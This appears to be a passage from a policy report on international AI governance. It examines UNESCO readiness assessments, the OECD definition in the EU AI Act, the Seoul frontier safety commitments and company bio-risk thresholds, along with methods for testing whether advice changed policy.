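UNESCO's members also asked for help with the first step. In Prague in December 2022, UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology and a tool for assessing the ethical impact of individual AI systems. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the readiness assessment checks whether existing laws are adequate and how much technical capacity public servants and institutions have. Its five parts are legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Each country also consults AI experts, data scientists and others before UNESCO and the government work out recommendations.

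Many of the findings concern capacity. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) gave examples from several countries:

- In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in urban areas. Most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.
- In South Africa, 15% of people had basic digital skills, against a global average of about 44%.
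- Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030.
- In Senegal, farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions did not work reliably in rural areas or local languages.

A new law would not solve any of these problems. A parliament could copy every principle in the Recommendation into law within a year, but the country might still have nobody able to inspect an AI system in a rural clinic.

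It is hard to say how many countries have completed the assessment, because UNESCO's headline figures count the countries it is working with. Those figures rose from about 50 to nearly 60 in ITU's 2025 report, and to over 70 in UNESCO's submission that November. Counting only countries whose findings UNESCO, a government or the press has made public gives a lower but more reliable figure of at least ten: Cambodia, Chile, Egypt, El Salvador, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Senegal and South Africa. The real total by late 2026 is probably much higher, because UNESCO was expecting reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba soon after Chile's.

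UNDP, the UN's development agency, separates finished work from unfinished. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 completed national assessments, of a different kind from UNESCO's, and mentions ten more in progress. UNESCO's trouble with record-keeping seems to go beyond AI. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of management and administration* (2026) found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking decisions, which limited how well its governing bodies could monitor them.

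Donors pay for much of the work. According to UNESCO's submission, projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, those funded by Japan cover 24, and those funded by the European Commission cover 18. If no country appears twice, that makes 57 of the 70 or so countries. Assessments suit donors because each is a single project that ends with a report, whereas inspectors need salaries every year, which have to come from the national budget.

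### Chile's path from assessment to policy

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report, according to ILIA, a Latin American index of AI development. Foresight, a Chilean consultancy, did the work under contract to UNESCO and in collaboration with the government. The work had four phases and took less than a year.

The assessment found that Chile's ministries did not coordinate clearly on data quality and governance, so agencies could not share information quickly and securely. The country had no policies on AI and the environment. It also had large gaps in knowledge about governing technology in the public sector, and little information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

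UNESCO wrote that the project was meant to provide recommendations for updating Chile's national AI policy and for developing new governance frameworks and institutions. In May 2024, the government adopted a revised policy and sent Congress a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. This is about as direct a path from advice to policy as an adviser could hope for, since the assessment was commissioned for a particular policy and that policy appeared soon afterwards.

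Chile would probably have updated its AI policy without UNESCO. It had adopted the first version in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and its decision to volunteer to go first shows that it was already interested in the subject. The bill's risk categories resemble those in the EU's AI Act, whose structure came from EU policymakers rather than UNESCO.

UNESCO more likely contributed to the content. A consultant paid by an outside organisation can write that ministries don't share data properly, which one ministry would find awkward to write about another. The policy and the bill are evidence that Chile took up the advice on paper. Evidence of a change in conduct would be agencies exchanging health or environmental data that they had previously kept to themselves.

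In other countries, the assessment deserves less credit because governments had acted before it was published. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025) notes that Egypt had launched its national strategy in January, before the report came out. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, helped to develop India's assessment. The Indian cabinet had approved the mission's budget of more than $1.2 billion in March 2024, almost two years before the assessment appeared. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that UNESCO prepared its assessment with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency, so El Salvador already had an AI agency before the assessment was finished.

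Laos and Cambodia are better places to look for an effect. The Lao government announced that its national strategy would draw on the assessment's findings, and the technology minister called the assessment "our strategic compass", according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. Cambodia's assessment found that the country had no finalised strategy and that responsibility was somewhat fragmented among institutions. Advice can change most where a government hasn't yet decided what to do, but these governments often also have the fewest people to carry out a strategy.

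### How the OECD definition reached the EU AI Act

OECD members adopted the AI Principles in May 2019. The text contains five principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. Like UNESCO's Recommendation, it is not binding. It also includes a short definition of an AI system, which UNESCO's text lacks, and this definition is more widely used than the principles.

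The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. OECD members approved a revised definition of AI in November 2023, about a month before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected the EU to incorporate the new definition. The table shows how the wording developed.

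| Element | OECD, 2019 | Commission's draft, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based | Software made with listed techniques | Machine-based | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Method | Not specified | Techniques in an annex | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs |
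| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | A system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The last two columns are deliberately almost identical, and the influence of a non-binding text on a law is rarely so easy to trace. According to a recital of the Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations on AI.

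However, the influence probably ran in both directions. The Commission's draft listed "content" among the outputs of AI two years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD's members approved the phrase. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 countries belong to the OECD, so many of the same governments were negotiating both texts at once.

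The new wording narrowed the Act's scope. The 2021 draft covered software made with any technique on a list that included "statistical approaches", which could have extended the law to much ordinary data analysis. The final version covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. EU governments had their own reasons for wanting a narrower law, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the OECD.

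A definition for policy discussions between ministries can leave some of its terms loose. The OECD, for example, explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after humans have delegated tasks to it. A company facing a fine, however, needs to know how much autonomy brings its product under the law. The European Commission had to issue guidelines on the legal definition of an AI system in February 2025, with examples of simple systems that fall outside it.

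The EU would certainly have regulated AI without the OECD, because the Commission had proposed a full law before the OECD revised its definition. The revised definition only determines which systems the Act covers. The EU wrote the Act's bans, duties and fines itself. The OECD therefore strongly influenced the Act's wording but affected conduct at most indirectly. The main practical benefit is that a company can classify a product once for several countries that use the same definition.

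UNESCO's text had much less visible influence on the Act, even on points where campaigners preferred it. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised the text's passages on sustainable AI, mass surveillance and the rights of people affected by AI, which it found missing from the Commission's draft. The final Act does let people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions. But members of the European Parliament and campaign groups had pressed for such rights, so it is hard to tell whether the UNESCO text had any effect.

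The OECD's sentence is probably the better model for an adviser who wants a legislature to adopt a text. It was short, came with explanatory notes and was ready when negotiators needed it. UNESCO's Recommendation has 141 paragraphs, most of them about what states "should" do, but it may be more useful to a ministry that wants a list of subjects to consider before it starts drafting.

### Why governments decline advice

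Governments usually reject a voluntary text by not acting on it rather than announcing a decision, so outsiders can't easily distinguish their reasons.

Sovereignty matters most where AI touches policing, public speech or data about citizens. UNESCO's Recommendation addresses governments' concerns about sovereignty by accepting that each state can regulate data generated in or passing through its territory. But it also says national rules must comply with human rights law, an area where some governments would least welcome outside scrutiny.

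Competition can lead even governments that have already legislated to delay their rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as part of a package to reduce the burden on European companies. It left the Act's definition of AI, borrowed from the OECD, unchanged because keeping it burdened no one.

A government that lacks the staff to act on UNESCO's AI recommendations can look the same as one that rejects them. A ministry with two people working on AI may agree with all of UNESCO's advice but have no time to act on it. A third person would help this ministry more than a better text. If a government objects to the content, extra staff will not resolve the objection.

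Some governments distrust the forum itself, whatever it recommends. The United States is the clearest case.

### The US departure from UNESCO

On 22 July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The stated reasons included UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011, which both Democratic and Republican administrations had opposed (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025). The State Department also accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of concentrating too much on the UN's development goals. These complaints concern the organisation as a whole and have little to do with AI.

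The withdrawal from UNESCO will probably change little in American AI policy. The United States had already left UNESCO under President Trump in 2018, and it attended the 2021 negotiations on the Recommendation only as an observer. Trump's first administration did endorse the OECD's AI principles in 2019, but the OECD is a smaller group in which the United States has more weight.

The effects elsewhere could be larger. Experts cited by Axios expect China to gain influence in the UN system. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) argues that the United States gives up its part in future discussions on education, culture and science. If UNESCO's members revise the Recommendation, China will be able to vote on the changes but the United States won't. Countries where American companies sell may then copy into their laws wording that the US government had no chance to amend.

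The US government's departure from UNESCO threatens the readiness assessments less than it threatens UNESCO's core budget, because the assessments rely heavily on outside donors. One donor, the McGovern Foundation, is American and can keep funding them after the government has left.

### Countries that receive standards they did not write

Many poorer countries complain that they are expected to adopt standards that others wrote. For example, a Kenyan or Cambodian company that sells AI software in Europe has to work with the OECD definition, which neither country's government helped to negotiate, since neither country belongs to the OECD or the EU. UNESCO's members accepted the general complaint in the Recommendation's preamble, which describes low- and middle-income countries as "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate" and warns against neglecting local knowledge.

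Many countries were absent when UNESCO negotiated its draft, although defenders of UN forums reply that these forums are poorer countries' main chance to take part. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records about 300 participants from 102 member states at the two negotiating sessions. The other 91 members, nearly half, sent nobody. Some may have been content with the draft, but others probably had no official to spare for ten days of negotiation.

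The Recommendation proposes equal regional representation, easier travel to meetings on AI, and money to help poorer countries participate. Under a less noticed clause, developers from countries that have ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. This would give a small state without a regulator some protection without any new staff, but only if the exporter or its government took the clause seriously.

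There are also standards that only the receiving countries can write. In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on building AI capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's finding that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Countries can check this with test questions developed with native speakers, even if they don't have their own frontier model. Senegal's government, for instance, could commission a test in Wolof and require any company that wants a public contract to pass it.

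## Influencing what AI companies do

When a government contract requires a safety test, a company has to pass it or lose the sale. International bodies buy very little AI and can't fine anyone, so their advice usually reaches companies less directly.

Public pledges are the most visible way to influence AI companies. Governments invite companies to a summit and announce a text that the companies have agreed to follow, which gives journalists, employees and rivals something specific to quote if a company breaks it. Shared definitions attract less attention, but they let evaluators test different companies' models for the same dangerous capability. Companies also respond to what they expect regulators to require, often before a law takes effect.

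Investors and public buyers could apply similar pressure. An investor has reason to ask how a company would handle an accident that might cost billions, and a ministry can require every bidder to have a published safety policy. But it is hard to find a documented case in which either made a leading AI developer change its rules on severe risks. Company staff who serve on advisory bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel, can take the body's conclusions back to their employer, but they can also bring their employer's preferences into the body's work.

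### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

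Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, where 16 companies made the most detailed pledge of the series. The law firm Freshfields notes that 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. They wanted proposals ready for the following summit, and named help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk.

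That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign its main statement. Almost two years later, the leading developers still use different thresholds. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether.

The summits' official names show how their subject widened, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. A broader agenda brings in more countries, but it also means that a promise made to one host has to be kept under a later host, who may have little interest in checking whether it was.

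### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the companies' pledge. Its main terms require each company to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, with input from its home government where appropriate
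- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't do so
- be open about how it carries this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Companies had to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text does not assign any government or organisation to check whether they comply.

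The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the latest full tally by the non-profit evaluator METR. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All three Chinese signatories are among these six, which matters because Chinese companies now make the best models that anyone can download. The total may have risen during 2026, because the EU and California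 have begun to require similar documents from some developers.

Some of the published policies also omit parts of what the pledge requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. By the simplest count, 60% of signatories kept their promise, but only 40% had put in writing when they would stop developing a model.

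### Three companies' thresholds for biological misuse

Most of these policies cover biological misuse, so it is a good test of whether they share a standard. The table summarises the main rules in three leading developers' policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
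|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2026 | April 2025 |
| Main threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Help compared with | Not stated | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
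| Additional threshold | Higher: the model can replace the few leading specialists needed for novel weapons | Lower: a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Higher: the model enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Main safeguards | Filters, special access for trusted users, tests of ways around the filters, security against theft | Safety training, monitoring, user checks, security against theft, a written safety case before outside release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and security during development |

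All three companies worry most about a model that lets non-experts do what only experts could before, and their safeguards overlap a good deal. But the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline date for its main threshold, but for novel weapons it compares a model with the best models of 2023.

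None of the main thresholds includes a number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to meet the threshold. Among 10,000 novices, 0.01% is one person, and one person could be enough to cause a disaster.

The policies also take competitors' actions into account. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model already has the same capability with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less risk. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

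That is hard to reconcile with the simple promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, and it published its reasons as the Seoul text requires. The research centre GovAI was divided about the change. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that competitors may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

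### Whether the thresholds came from the summits

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit and eight months before Seoul. METR had introduced the idea earlier that year, and Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* records that Google DeepMind became the third developer with one in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Governments in Seoul therefore largely wrote down a basic method that a few developers and METR had already worked out.

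The summit had more effect on the companies that adopted policies later. METR compared three policies in August 2024. By 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, it listed at least eight, including those of Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These five are the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. They might eventually have copied their competitors anyway, but the deadline better explains the timing.

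The documents' references show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind cites a British government paper on safety practices, METR's list of policies, rivals' frameworks, and technical reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. So official advice reached the company, alongside several industry sources. Anthropic cites no summit text for its biological thresholds. Its policy mentions California's AI law, mainly to explain that the company addresses the law's definitions in separate documents.

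Under the Seoul text, thresholds should also align with international agreements that bind the company's home government. For biology, the obvious one is the Biological Weapons Convention, but none of the three companies' threshold definitions mentions it. Citing it would not have settled much, because the Convention doesn't define how much help from an AI system is too much. The Convention's planned science body could usefully work on a definition.

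Companies can currently reword their thresholds without needing an outside body's agreement, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with its threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may well be one, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach.

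### How the EU's code of practice gives the pledges legal weight

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act doesn't specify how, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show the Commission that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

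The code turns the companies' habit of setting thresholds into something a regulator can check. In a passage that METR quotes, it requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Requiring an unreached tier stops a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. The requirement that tiers be measurable will be harder to apply, because the Commission will have to decide whether "meaningful" help to a novice is measurable when the company gives no number.

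California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, but violating its published framework can now be a breach of the law.

OpenAI (2026) responded on 28 May with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without making every extra promise a legal risk, but it also makes those promises easier to weaken.

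The legal and voluntary documents can address disasters of very different scales. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's new document defines systemic risk as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. An adviser who asks companies to prevent "catastrophic" misuse needs to specify the scale.

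Legal deadlines seem to have made AI companies' frameworks more complete sooner than they have made them firmer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published more complete frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

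The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, six days after company heads spoke to the Security Council, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published policies, so the accord did not address the Seoul signatories that had not published any.

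Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes agreeing on triggers in advance and pairing each with an action. For example, if there were evidence that AI had helped someone without advanced training overcome laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement, models would have to be independently tested before release. This would improve on most published thresholds because outsiders could observe the trigger and would know what should follow.

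### Scoring companies against their pledges

The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), concerns an earlier US pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the 16 companies that had agreed to eight commitments, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

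The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed about a year after the others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The forum may help its members keep their promises, or companies with large safety teams may just be more likely to join it.

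Security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was the weakest area. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% for it, while the main text gives 22.9%. The other results show that 17% is correct. Three companies met two of the three indicators, eleven met none, and the remaining two can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

OpenAI's score shows how the method works. The table sorts its results by commitment.

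| Commitment | Indicators | Met by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by internal and external attackers | 3 | 3 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

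OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. It lost one point each for detecting insider threats, reporting its models' limitations, reporting their appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points, so lacking a programme to detect insider threats lowers the score as much as failing to help citizens understand AI. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total because it has seven indicators, while model weight security makes up 10%. Giving all eight commitments equal weight would raise OpenAI's score slightly, to 85%, so the weighting matters less here than what each point means.

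The researchers awarded points based on public documents and did not inspect the companies. OpenAI may have had a programme against insider threats that it kept private for good reason, but it would still have lost the point. Meta received credit for protecting children through its partnerships, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some companies scored well on marking AI-made images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The score also gives equal credit to practices that companies began before the pledge and those they began because of it.

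Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that fit each company's business, and public reports that let others verify them. The Seoul pledge partly follows this advice, since it requires each company to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria each. Such an assessment can reveal weaknesses in a policy, but not whether the company follows it. Checking that would require access to test results, internal decisions and people who were present when a model neared its threshold.

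### Whether companies steer the advice they receive

Critics accuse AI companies of using UN platforms to shape rules in their favour. A company can send specialists and a finished draft to a meeting where many delegations have neither. It can propose tests it already passes, and a well-publicised pledge can make a law seem less urgent. The dispute over the UN panel's donors came from the same suspicion.

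AI companies openly seek influence. Anthropic lists "policy advocacy" among the ways it will promote its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards do little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This is probably true, since someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the least protected model. The claim also suits a company that has already paid for its safeguards and wants its competitors to pay too.

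The usual reply is that regulators need information that companies have. Only the developer can routinely test a model before adding safeguards. OpenAI did this with its research tool and reported that the version without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic found and disclosed five cases of biological misuse among its own users. Governments would have struggled to learn either fact on their own, and a panel without anyone from industry might not know what to ask for.

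Both sides have a point, because companies bring two kinds of material to these meetings. What a model can do, how often people try to misuse it and what a safeguard costs are facts that others can check. Which companies a rule should cover, when it should start and who should enforce it are choices in which the company has an interest. An adviser can use the facts once someone independent has confirmed them, and should treat the rest as lobbying, even when it is good advice. Some further checks help in doubtful cases:

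| What to check | Suggests useful expertise | Suggests steering |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Outsiders can repeat the test | Only the company has seen the data |
| Cost | The company would have to change its own conduct | The company already complies and its rivals don't |
| Exceptions | They apply to everyone and have a stated reason | They happen to fit the company's products |
| Drafting record | Changes follow published arguments | Changes follow private meetings |
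| Consistency | The company supports the same rule at home | It praises the rule at the UN and lobbies against it at home |

No single row of the table is conclusive, because a company can propose a good rule that also helps its business, as some DNA suppliers have with mandatory screening. The checks can be done only if a body publishes its drafts, the comments it received and its members' interests, which its mandate can require from the start.

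Officials who borrow text from a company's policy should be especially careful with its exceptions. If an international standard copied Google DeepMind's allowance for weaker safeguards at other developers, every developer could cite the least careful one to justify relaxing its own protections. The allowance may be reasonable for one company deciding on one release, but it would defeat the purpose of a common rule.

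Amodei has asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic already restricts such use, so the ban alone would require little change from the company. The ban could be harder on developers that let anyone download their models, because they can't filter what people do with them afterwards. But Amodei also asked for verification, which would presumably open Anthropic to inspection too. Diplomats could test how serious he is by asking the company to accept outside verification of its own biological safeguards before the ban exists.

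## Testing whether advice changed anything

An evaluator has to ask how far laws, budgets or conduct moved in the direction of an envoy's advice and, separately, how much of that movement would have happened anyway. An envoy's annual report usually lists meetings, visits and the governments that welcomed the work, none of which means the advice was adopted.

### A scale of influence

| Step | Evidence needed | False sign to discount |
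|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A dated memo, question or reply that deals with the content | Attendance at the launch |
| Cited | A decision or budget paper that uses a specific point from the advice | A polite mention in a preamble |
| Copied into a decision | Wording, a number or a date that earlier drafts lacked | Shared vocabulary |
| Funded or enforced | A budget line, a staffed office, an inspection or a penalty | A promise of money |
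| Followed in practice | Test results, purchases or records from laboratories and companies | A published policy |
| Harm reduced | A measured fall, compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Some quiet years |

Advice can skip steps on the scale, as when a company follows a recommendation that no government has put into law. Harm can also decrease for reasons unrelated to the advice, so a high score does not by itself prove influence.

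Meetings are easy to count, but their number is nearly useless as evidence that advice changed anything, because a host can raise it by paying for flights. Shared vocabulary is more misleading, because a law and a UN report that both call for "trustworthy AI" may have taken the phrase from a third text. An unusual detail that appears in both, such as a threshold, an exception or even a mistake, is much better evidence that the report influenced the law.

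The last step is hardest to score for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen is 1% a year, and good advice halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the advice and 95% with it, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing from such a decade. For these risks, it makes more sense to stop at the fifth step and measure conduct, for instance by counting how many dangerous test orders DNA suppliers catch.

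### Following the documents

Process tracing means following dated documents from the advice to the decision:

1. Write down the exact recommendation and the date when decision-makers could first have read it, including in drafts.
2. Compare the last version of the decision from before that date with the first one after it.
3. Find out from minutes, letters or interviews who proposed each change and why.
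4. List rival explanations, such as an election or a cheaper product, and check whether the documents fit them better.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert advice, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) calls research on whether such advice changed policy straightforward but painstaking. He says researchers should identify credible outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, and examine policy before, during and after the experts' activity.

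The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on the ozone layer, is a good case to practise on. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and sprays, were damaging the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The treaty required a 50% cut in the main CFCs. It also required members to reassess the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which could advise but not decide.

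UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) lists the panels' findings beside the treaty decisions of the same period. Between 1990 and 1992, the technology experts identified substitutes in all sectors that would allow a virtual phase-out of CFCs between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in 1992, treaty members agreed to earlier phase-out dates, including moving the CFC deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996, which is within the experts' range.

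The match is suggestive, but members had reason to hurry regardless of what the technology experts wrote. In the same two years, scientists detected ozone loss outside the tropics in spring and summer as well as winter. The panels also wrote this history themselves. To settle the matter, an evaluator would need the negotiating drafts and a record of who proposed 1996.

### Comparing with those who did not take part

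Documents can show how a decision came about, but not what would have happened without the advice. To learn that, researchers need a comparison.

Suppose DNA suppliers in one group of countries receive guidance, and the share that screen orders rises from 40% to 70%. In similar countries without the guidance, the share rises from 30% to 50%. The first group gained 30 percentage points and the second gained 20, so the estimated effect of the guidance is 10 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. That is doubtful when the first group volunteered, since volunteers have often already begun to change.

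Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, so there are no non-members for a long-run comparison. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared chemicals instead. She counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible CFC substitutes, and those that mentioned hazardous air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to the pollutants, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after 1987 and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weighted the pollutants so that together they resembled the substitutes before 1987, gave increases of only 135% and 180%. Both methods found clear increases, but their size depended heavily on the comparison.

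Her study measures the treaty's effect, not the panels'. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, the year members formally endorsed the panels, so the timing can't separate the panels' effect from the treaty's.

The evidence is thinner for a voluntary text. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examines a non-binding code on hiring health workers from abroad. Researchers questioned informants in four high-income countries 11 months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. Interviews are a weak way to find out whether policy would have been different without the code, because officials may not know where a colleague's idea came from. But officials who had used the code would have had little reason to hide it.

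Whether a measure works is also a separate question from whether advice led anyone to adopt it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* points out that many tobacco policies have proved effective at the national level, which leaves open whether countries needed a treaty to adopt them. Similarly, evidence that DNA screening catches dangerous orders would not show that a UN recommendation led anyone to screen.

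### What research on treaties has found

If binding treaties rarely work, non-binding advice might seem unlikely to work either. "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a ten-year evidence review led by Steven Hoffman, appeared in PNAS in 2022. According to his account for Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group, his team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations.

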